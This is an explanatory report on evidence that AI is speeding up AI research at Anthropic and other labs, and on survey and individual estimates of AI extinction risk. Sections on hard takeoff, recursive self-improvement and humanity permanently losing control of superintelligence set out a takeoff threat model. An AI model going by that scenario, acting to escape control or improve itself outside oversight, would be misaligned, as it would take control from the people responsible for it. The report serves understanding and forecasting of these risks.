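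The acceleration began before AI was leading much research. Anthropic grades its research work by how much of it AI does. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that less than 1% of the work was at this level in February 2026, and 26% was by August. None of the areas Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Any contribution AI made in late 2025 was therefore as an assistant, and METR thinks other causes of the acceleration probably played a large role at that stage.

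If AI's contribution grew through the year, either the other causes faded at about the same rate and the overall pace stayed at about 2, or they didn't fade and the pace was still rising in October 2026. The second possibility is much closer to the start of a takeoff, but a handful of benchmark scores can't show which happened.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than the benchmarks suggest. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the company's best internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae, people had put little effort into their answers and making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

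To do the same work 12 times as fast, a person must cut the total hours it takes, including meetings, reading and waiting for experiments, by eleven-twelfths. People can honestly report a speedup this large if they count extra work they would never have bothered to do by hand, but that work is usually worth less than the work they would have done first.

The polls also fit badly with METR's own estimate. METR had guessed that researchers must become 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. If each further 3.5-fold gain doubled progress again, a 12-fold gain would make progress about four times as fast, more than the threefold speedup that METR considered plausible.

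Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tries to specify what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain means. On one straightforward reading, it means Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI at all and technical staff who could each do every kind of work four times as fast. The post describes it as very unlikely that AI was worth that much. Few people answering a quick poll will have had this comparison in mind.

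Careful measurement has problems too. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The follow-up therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and probably underestimated how much AI sped up the work.

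Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that eight times the code would make researchers √8, or about 2.8, times as productive, if they used to spend half their time coding and a standard formula for combining different kinds of work holds. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the result is between 2.3 and 2.7.

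Kwa's calculation assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, but AI may write longer programs. If half of the new code is padding, the useful amount has risen fourfold and the gain is only twofold, which is still large and much more believable than a twelvefold gain.

Small surveys can also contain simple errors. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended larger samples and more finely graded answers.

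### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to list which important evidence it could not discuss.

Readers can therefore examine the benchmark result, but they can't check how METR got from it to the 80% or see its analysis of what might slow Anthropic down. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion and changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR's team disagreed about it, so other researchers with the same files might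 have reached a different number.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other companies a roadmap for going faster. This concern is reasonable if the causes are real, because the evidence that would best convince outsiders that a feedback loop exists would also help them build one.

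Anthropic's public estimates give some reason to want outside checks. In August the company wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, but the estimate is far too uncertain to distinguish that from 2. METR concluded that the August report understated the acceleration overall, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In a later filing for its stock market listing, the company stated that it had crossed this threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expected from its next models.

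Outsiders can run some checks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli ran one using public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

### Easy tests and a slow start

The index consists of tasks that a computer or language model can grade. Companies can train their models on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. In a March 2026 note, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests. Progress on messier work, including much of research, may not have doubled.

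Tests could also understate any acceleration. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics tests are not improving much faster than before, even while AI solves problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

METR also raises the possibility that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. Kaplan's figures give this some support. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the paper, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 on Anthropic's index, its successor at 133, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, at 140. OpenAI's o1, released some months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores 142.5. So Anthropic was behind at the time, and a company that is behind can move quickly for a while by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller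 when measured against other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones.

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on a capability index is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. A doubling in the index's rate of increase may therefore not mean that ability is improving twice as fast.

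This objection is partly testable. If points on the index become easier to gain above a certain score, every company's line should bend upward at that score, whatever the date. If the lines instead bend at different scores, when each company starts to rely heavily on AI for research, the scale is a less likely explanation.

Kaplan's paper shows that the choice of measure can change how much progress models appear to have made. It compares the index with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and carry out tasks. The three Claude Sonnet models above have almost the same loss despite the ten-point difference in their index scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137 on the index, while o3 scores 149.

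OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss to set common limits on the pace of development, and Kaplan responded that loss was not enough by itself. The index is the better measure of acceleration, because improvements in later training can make a model much better at research without changing its loss. But companies have only recently begun to spend heavily on later training, and the gains from expanding it may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier acceleration in METR's measure, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

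### The speed-up of 2024

AI progress has already sped up once, in 2024. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the previous two years, with the change coming in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally by fitting eight candidate trends to each of four measures of ability. It found a clear acceleration in several of the measures, which seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Most of the data came from programming and mathematics, so this result has the same weakness as METR's.

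The 2024 episode is a useful precedent because AI was doing very little AI research then. Companies had found a better way to train models, and the pace of progress nearly doubled without a feedback loop. It then stayed at about the new level for well over a year, whereas a strong feedback loop should have kept raising it. A similar discovery at Anthropic in late 2025 could have produced a graph much like the one METR published.

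### Google's steady progress

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

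Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's words in an interview may well be looser than those of a technical report, but the two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be a major factor in every new model by supplying much of the extra effort needed to keep progress at the same pace.

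If both companies' accounts are right, Anthropic should be pulling away from Google. A company that makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace in one year gains a year on a rival that makes only one year's worth. Some of that gain could be hidden in unreleased models, and some may have gone into catching up. But if Google's best models are still close to Anthropic's at the end of 2027, either Anthropic's doubled pace did not last or Google has sped up too.

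OpenAI shows small public signs of AI's help. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a July 2026 analysis of contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which a contributor added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. This shows that programmers were getting more done, but not how much faster OpenAI's models were improving as a result.

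### Discoveries and research taste

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records to examine whether language models had increased the rate at which people make discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A company can't improve these records by training its models for a particular test, and anyone can check the dates.

Discoveries are an indirect guide to how fast AI is improving, though. Once AI becomes just good enough to find a certain kind of software flaw, it can find thousands within weeks, as Anthropic's Mythos did, even if AI's ability has been rising steadily. The rate of discovery may then fall as the easy finds run out, and it also depends on how many people use AI and how much they spend. The record of new algorithms matters most for the feedback loop, since better algorithms can be used to build AI.

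The loop also needs AI that chooses good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this with *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while the same coding agent runs all the experiments, so differences in programming skill do not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model that December was a quarter to a third as efficient as the best expert attempts.

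This is some of the best evidence that the loop is getting stronger, because research taste is the difference between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher. But it can take months to learn whether a company's research directions were right, and eight self-contained tasks do not test that kind of judgement. The experts were also outsiders to the problems and lacked the years of experience that a laboratory's own researchers have. If the result carried over fully to Anthropic's research, people would presumably be leading much less than three-quarters of it.

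### Two years of progress in one

Even if METR is right, a doubled pace is not yet a takeoff. Takeoff starts at roughly human ability, and people still lead most of the research at Anthropic. A doubled pace is also too slow for a hard takeoff. If going from human level to far beyond it would have taken ten years at the old pace, it would take five at twice that pace. Anthropic would have to go ten times as fast as before to do it within a year, which is a hard takeoff in the looser sense.

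So a great deal depends on whether the pace is still increasing. Several histories would give the same two years of progress in the first year and very different amounts in the second:

| What happened in the first year | Progress in the first year, in years at the old pace | Progress in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump worth one year, with the old pace otherwise unchanged | 2 | 1 |
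| The pace doubled at the start and stayed there | 2 | 2 |
| The pace rose in a straight line from 1 to 3, and keeps rising | 2 | 4 |
| The pace grew exponentially from 1 to 3.5, and keeps growing | 2 | 7 |

The first row is a pure case of Ord's objection, and the second resembles what happened in 2024. A feedback loop might produce the last two, though it would not necessarily continue for a second year.

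The rows already differ within the first year, but the difference is too small to detect in METR's data. With a constant doubled pace, each half of the year brings one year of progress, while with exponential growth the first half brings 0.7 years and the second 1.3. METR's estimate for the whole year has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and an estimate for half a year would rest on even fewer models.

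### What to look for in the next 12 months

The difference between the rows soon becomes easy to detect. In the first six months of the second year, the single jump would bring half a year of progress at the old pace, the constant doubled pace would bring one year, and exponential growth would bring about 2.4 years. If Anthropic lets METR score its unreleased models again in the middle of 2027, even a rough estimate should rule out at least one of the two extremes, the single jump or exponential growth.

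Ord's objection means that model size has to be considered separately. If a new model improves on Mythos but was trained with about the same computing power, a larger training run can't explain the improvement. If several such models stay on the steeper trend line, the single jump becomes a poor explanation for that trend.

It is also useful to compare the pace with the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic published that share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and wants other companies to release similar figures. If the share rises from 26% to, say, 60% while the pace stays at 2, AI's growing help is probably only making up for harder problems, as it may already be doing at Google. If the pace rises along with the share, a feedback loop is more likely. The evidence would be stronger still if Google's steady line began to bend upward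 as its researchers handed more of their work to AI.

Deliberate delays will make any acceleration harder to detect. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, but even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, a doubled pace would have averaged about 1.8 times the normal pace over the year, so a delay of this length could not hide a sevenfold pace. A longer pause, or the loss of many more researchers to other work, could make a strong feedback loop look weak.

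One of Kaplan's proposals could give much better evidence, although he made it for safety reasons. He suggests that companies wait before using their most advanced models internally to develop the next ones. Researchers would meanwhile have to work with the previous model. If their progress sped up sharply each time they got a new model, each generation of AI would be speeding up work on the next, while little change would mean that better AI was adding little to the speed of research.

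## Estimates of extinction risk and where they come from

Even clear proof that AI had begun to speed up AI research would not show how likely people are to die as a result. Nobody can measure that probability, so researchers and journalists ask people how likely they think it is. The published answers range from a fraction of a percent to near certainty, partly because many of them refer to different events and different dates.

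### A panel of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one of the most precisely worded surveys. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). It asked the panel its ninth set of questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey defined an AI catastrophe as an event in which AI directly causes the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period.

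In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median expert gave a catastrophe caused by AI a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The experts' medians for a catastrophe of the same size from any cause were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. A group of AI models gave a higher estimate of the AI risk than the experts, at 6% by 2050.

The institute also asked for forecasts under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but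 the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is riskier because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would be large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 2% for a larger AI disaster by the same year. Superforecasters put the chance of the smaller disaster at 70%, and the public put it at 35%.

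None of these figures is for extinction, which the same experts might think far less likely. The institute's best-known extinction estimates come from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about such risks and tried to change one another's minds. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3%. The Australian trade publication IDM mentioned the tournament in 2026 but reported only a figure near 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median.

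### A million deaths or $100 billion

A much more alarming number comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, June 2026), which surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The study was run by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and its experts worked in universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. It used the Delphi method. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers.

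The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming business as usual. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists the highest figures: 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, 18% for concentration of power, 16.6% for an AI arms race and 12.8% for false information.

These estimates are hard to compare with the institute's 0.3% by the same year because the MIT study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or, as IDM adds, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute requires about 800 times as many deaths. The financial threshold is even easier to reach. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in cybercrime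 losses in 2025, so five years at that rate would pass $100 billion. If AI came to be behind most such crime, and if the losses were counted together, ordinary fraud could meet the study's definition of catastrophe without any deaths.

The institute's question about smaller disasters is a fairer comparison. Its experts gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 15%, which is close to the MIT figures. The calculation is rough because it combines two medians, and because the institute's question covers all AI-driven events while the MIT study covered each risk separately. Still, the two groups may not disagree much about the next five years.

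Adding up the MIT figures would not give a total risk, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helped someone release an engineered virus could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round and lists earlier ones with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In the last two rounds, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. One version of its question asked, with no time limit, how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Other respondents, chosen at random, got slightly different versions, including one limited to the next hundred years.

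*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of an October 2023 survey. When asked about extinction risk without a time limit, respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. Across all versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Because the answers date from 2024, they do not reflect how researchers reacted to the speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic.

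In a smaller survey, the computer security news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, but it doesn't define "catastrophe" by a death toll or any other threshold. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error on that share would be almost ten percentage points either way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. It also reports that 37.9% named misuse by people as the main danger of the next ten years, while 20.4% named misaligned AI.

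In November the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, was before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the probability at between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number.

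RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, in which University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. This seems to suggest less concern than AI Impacts' surveys do, but a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. That seems to have been true of AI Impacts' respondents. In the latest round, 83% called the spread of AI-made false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

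### What the same people said about takeoff

Some of these surveys also asked how fast AI would improve once it reached human level. The most direct question is in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely it was that AI would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10% within two years of that point and 75% within thirty.

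Two years is about twice as long as a hard takeoff can last, even in the looser sense, so these respondents would presumably have given a hard takeoff a probability of less than 10%, and a takeoff within days a much lower one. These probabilities all assumed that human-level AI had arrived, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of that happening by 2040.

Müller and Bostrom also asked about the long-run effect of such AI on humanity. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe. The four groups they surveyed gave quite different answers:

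- People at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 15% for superintelligence within two years and an average of 24% for existential catastrophe.
- People at a conference on the philosophy of AI gave 10% and 18%.
- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence gave 5% and 6%.
- The hundred most cited AI authors, of whom 29 replied, gave 5% and 8%.

The two groups that thought a fast takeoff was more likely also gave catastrophe a much higher chance. This would make sense if people see speed as part of the danger, but the groups differed in many other ways, and four groups are too few to show a cause.

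In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how human-level AI would affect the pace of global technological progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median 20% chance that progress would increase dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Of those who answered a question on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, 29% thought it more likely than not, 21% gave about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as extinction.

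In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts worded this argument to allow a feedback loop of almost five years. A researcher could agree with it and still expect a four-year takeoff, so agreement is not a forecast of a hard takeoff.

In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% of respondents thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. On a separate question, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system might become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Neither question covered how long a takeoff would last.

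### Individual statements in 2026

Most people who heard a probability of extinction in 2026 probably heard it from one person rather than a survey. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and estimated the chance that all humans would die. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hubinger's reply: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that the danger came from superintelligence arising through recursive self-improvement rather than from present chatbots.

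News reports soon changed the date. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's horizon correctly, but the summary above it says AI could wipe out humanity "this decade." That would move the deadline from 2036 to around 2030, and seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's date.

In the same week, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said on the BBC's Newsnight that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, according to International Business Times Australia. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Since the number and time frame match Hubinger's, he seems to have been agreeing with a figure already in the news rather than making a separate estimate.

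Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Irving named no time horizon, whereas Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's 50% could be compatible with Hubinger's figure, because someone might give extinction a 15% chance within ten years and a 50% chance over all future time.

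Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another interviewee, also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say on the subject, and that safety teams were overrepresented.

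Even the event can change as people repeat a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. International Business Times Australia gives his figure as 10% to 25% for "civilizational catastrophe," which people could survive.

| Group or person | Event | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of academics, 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | Existential catastrophe, if human-level AI exists | Long run | 18% (mean) |
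| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
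| International experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% (medians) |
| The same experts, assuming rapid progress by 2030 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% (medians) |
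| AI researchers, October 2026 (Cybernews) | Catastrophe caused by AI | This century | Over 40% of them gave at least 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |

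### Who answers

Differences in the time horizon and the event being forecast explain only some of the spread in estimates. Hubinger's probability of extinction within ten years is more than three times the tournament specialists' probability of extinction by 2100. The main reason may be selection, since people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety and to attend events about it.

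Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked in its survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the two surveys' results partly to who chose to attend. It lists other possible reasons, including the two years of AI progress between the surveys and the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question.

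The same worry applies to AI Impacts, since only 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part, and only 10% in 2024. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its invitations do not mention risk, that it pays people to answer, and that about 95% of those who start the survey finish it. Its best evidence is that in 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Activists therefore can't have produced that median, but it also doesn't depend on respondents having thought about the question.

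Some people decline to take the survey for the opposite reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. AI Impacts thinks few people do so after reading the questions. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names. If these researchers are more worried than average, as the statements of 2026 suggest but can't establish, including more of them would raise the figures.

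### How the question is worded

Dietterich objected that many of the questions assume the outlook of people who already believe in existential risk. Asking people about extinction may make it seem more likely to them than it would if they were listing their own worries. University College London's open question avoids this problem, but it doesn't produce probability estimates.

AI Impacts' phrase also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and disempowerment without extinction a 9% chance should answer 10%. A headline that reports this as a "10% chance of extinction" overstates that person's estimate of extinction tenfold. Readers can't work out extinction's share from the published answers.

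Surveys that use words instead of numbers are even harder to interpret. In September 2026 the polling company Public First asked 2,100 American adults about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that 63% saw a real risk. Of all respondents, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Someone might well call the risk moderate whether they put it at 5% or 30%.

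Numerical estimates can be vague too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that people inside an AI company may use "a 10% chance of doom" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

### Mean and median

In AI Impacts' latest survey, the mean is nearly twice the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The writer Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and the top quarter answered between 25% and 100%. Five people who answered 1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 60% would have a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, which is similar to the survey's result. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is the right figure for someone who trusts the researchers equally and wants to give every answer the same weight.

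Medians can also exaggerate change. The median on AI Impacts' main question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or higher. That share was already between 37.8% and 51.4% in 2023, and it was 51% in 2024, so researchers may have become only a little more worried.

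Comparing a median with a mean can be just as misleading. In Müller and Bostrom's tables, the mean estimate was 19% for superintelligence within two years and 18% for existential catastrophe. The median for superintelligence within two years was 10%, and comparing it with the 18% mean would wrongly suggest that their respondents thought catastrophe nearly twice as likely as a fast takeoff.

### What forecasters assume about governments

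Some estimates are low because the forecaster expects somebody to prevent the disaster. A commenter on Hanania's post argues that forecasters who don't expect a huge AI disaster may be predicting that governments will pass rules to prevent one, so their optimism is no argument against such rules. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

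Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 40% chance if governments do nothing and a 2% chance if they act firmly, and thinks governments are 90% likely to act firmly. Her overall probability is 5.8%. Another forecaster might give 5.8% whatever governments do. A survey would record the same answer from both, although the first thinks firm action prevents almost all the danger and the second thinks it makes no difference.

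Saeri and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking their experts about two cases, one of which assumed practical, cost-effective precautions. With those precautions, the number of risks the experts put above 10% fell from 18 to five, although all 24 stayed above 5%.

Paul Christiano's September 2026 statement, quoted by Axios, is also conditional. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it "without more robust alignment", and says that most people could then die. Williams's 70% likewise applies only to a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. To get an overall probability of extinction from it, one would also need to know how likely Williams thinks that world is and how much danger would remain if companies did slow down.

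## Comparing takeoff forecasts with extinction estimates

Williams's 70% depends on whether governments or companies slow AI down. An estimate of extinction risk also depends on how likely a hard takeoff is, although forecasters rarely say so. The usual rule for splitting a probability into cases makes this explicit:

P(extinction) = P(takeoff) × P(extinction given takeoff) + P(no takeoff) × P(extinction given no takeoff)

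"Takeoff" here means a hard takeoff in the looser sense, and "extinction" means extinction caused by AI. Estimates of the two need the same deadline. Suppose Dina gives a hard takeoff within ten years a 10% chance. If it happens, she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within those ten years, and if it doesn't, a 0.1% chance. The takeoff case adds 3% (10% × 30%) and the no-takeoff case adds 0.09% (90% × 0.1%), so her overall estimate of extinction within ten years is about 3.1%.

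Nearly all of Dina's estimated risk comes from a hard takeoff, but only because she puts the risk without one at 0.1%. "No takeoff" in the formula includes soft takeoffs as well as futures in which AI stalls. If she put the risk in those futures at 5%, the second term would be 4.5% and the total 7.5%, so most of the risk would come from futures without a hard takeoff.

Two people with the same total can hold very different views, just as Anna and Carla both gave a fast takeoff 8% for opposite reasons. In the Financial Times in September 2026, Tim Harford wondered whether exchanging such totals is a good way to start a serious conversation about preventing disaster or to avoid having that conversation.

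### Whether one person's numbers fit together

The formula can also expose a contradiction. Suppose Farah gives a hard takeoff by 2030 a 30% chance and an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance, the same as the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Her chance of catastrophe can't be smaller than the part that comes through takeoff:

30% × P(catastrophe given takeoff) ≤ 0.3%

So she must think a hard takeoff would have at most a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030. The chance would be as high as 1% only if she saw no other route to catastrophe. If half of her 0.3% came from, say, terrorists using ordinary AI to make a virus, the limit would be 0.5%.

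That may seem very low for someone who takes superintelligence seriously, but Farah could have good reasons for it. A takeoff that starts in 2029 leaves little time for a tenth of humanity to die before the deadline, even if people have already lost control. Or the companies might keep control of what they build. Governments might also step in once they see what is happening. (If she expects them to prevent the takeoff altogether, she should already have lowered her 30%, and she can't count the same intervention again.)

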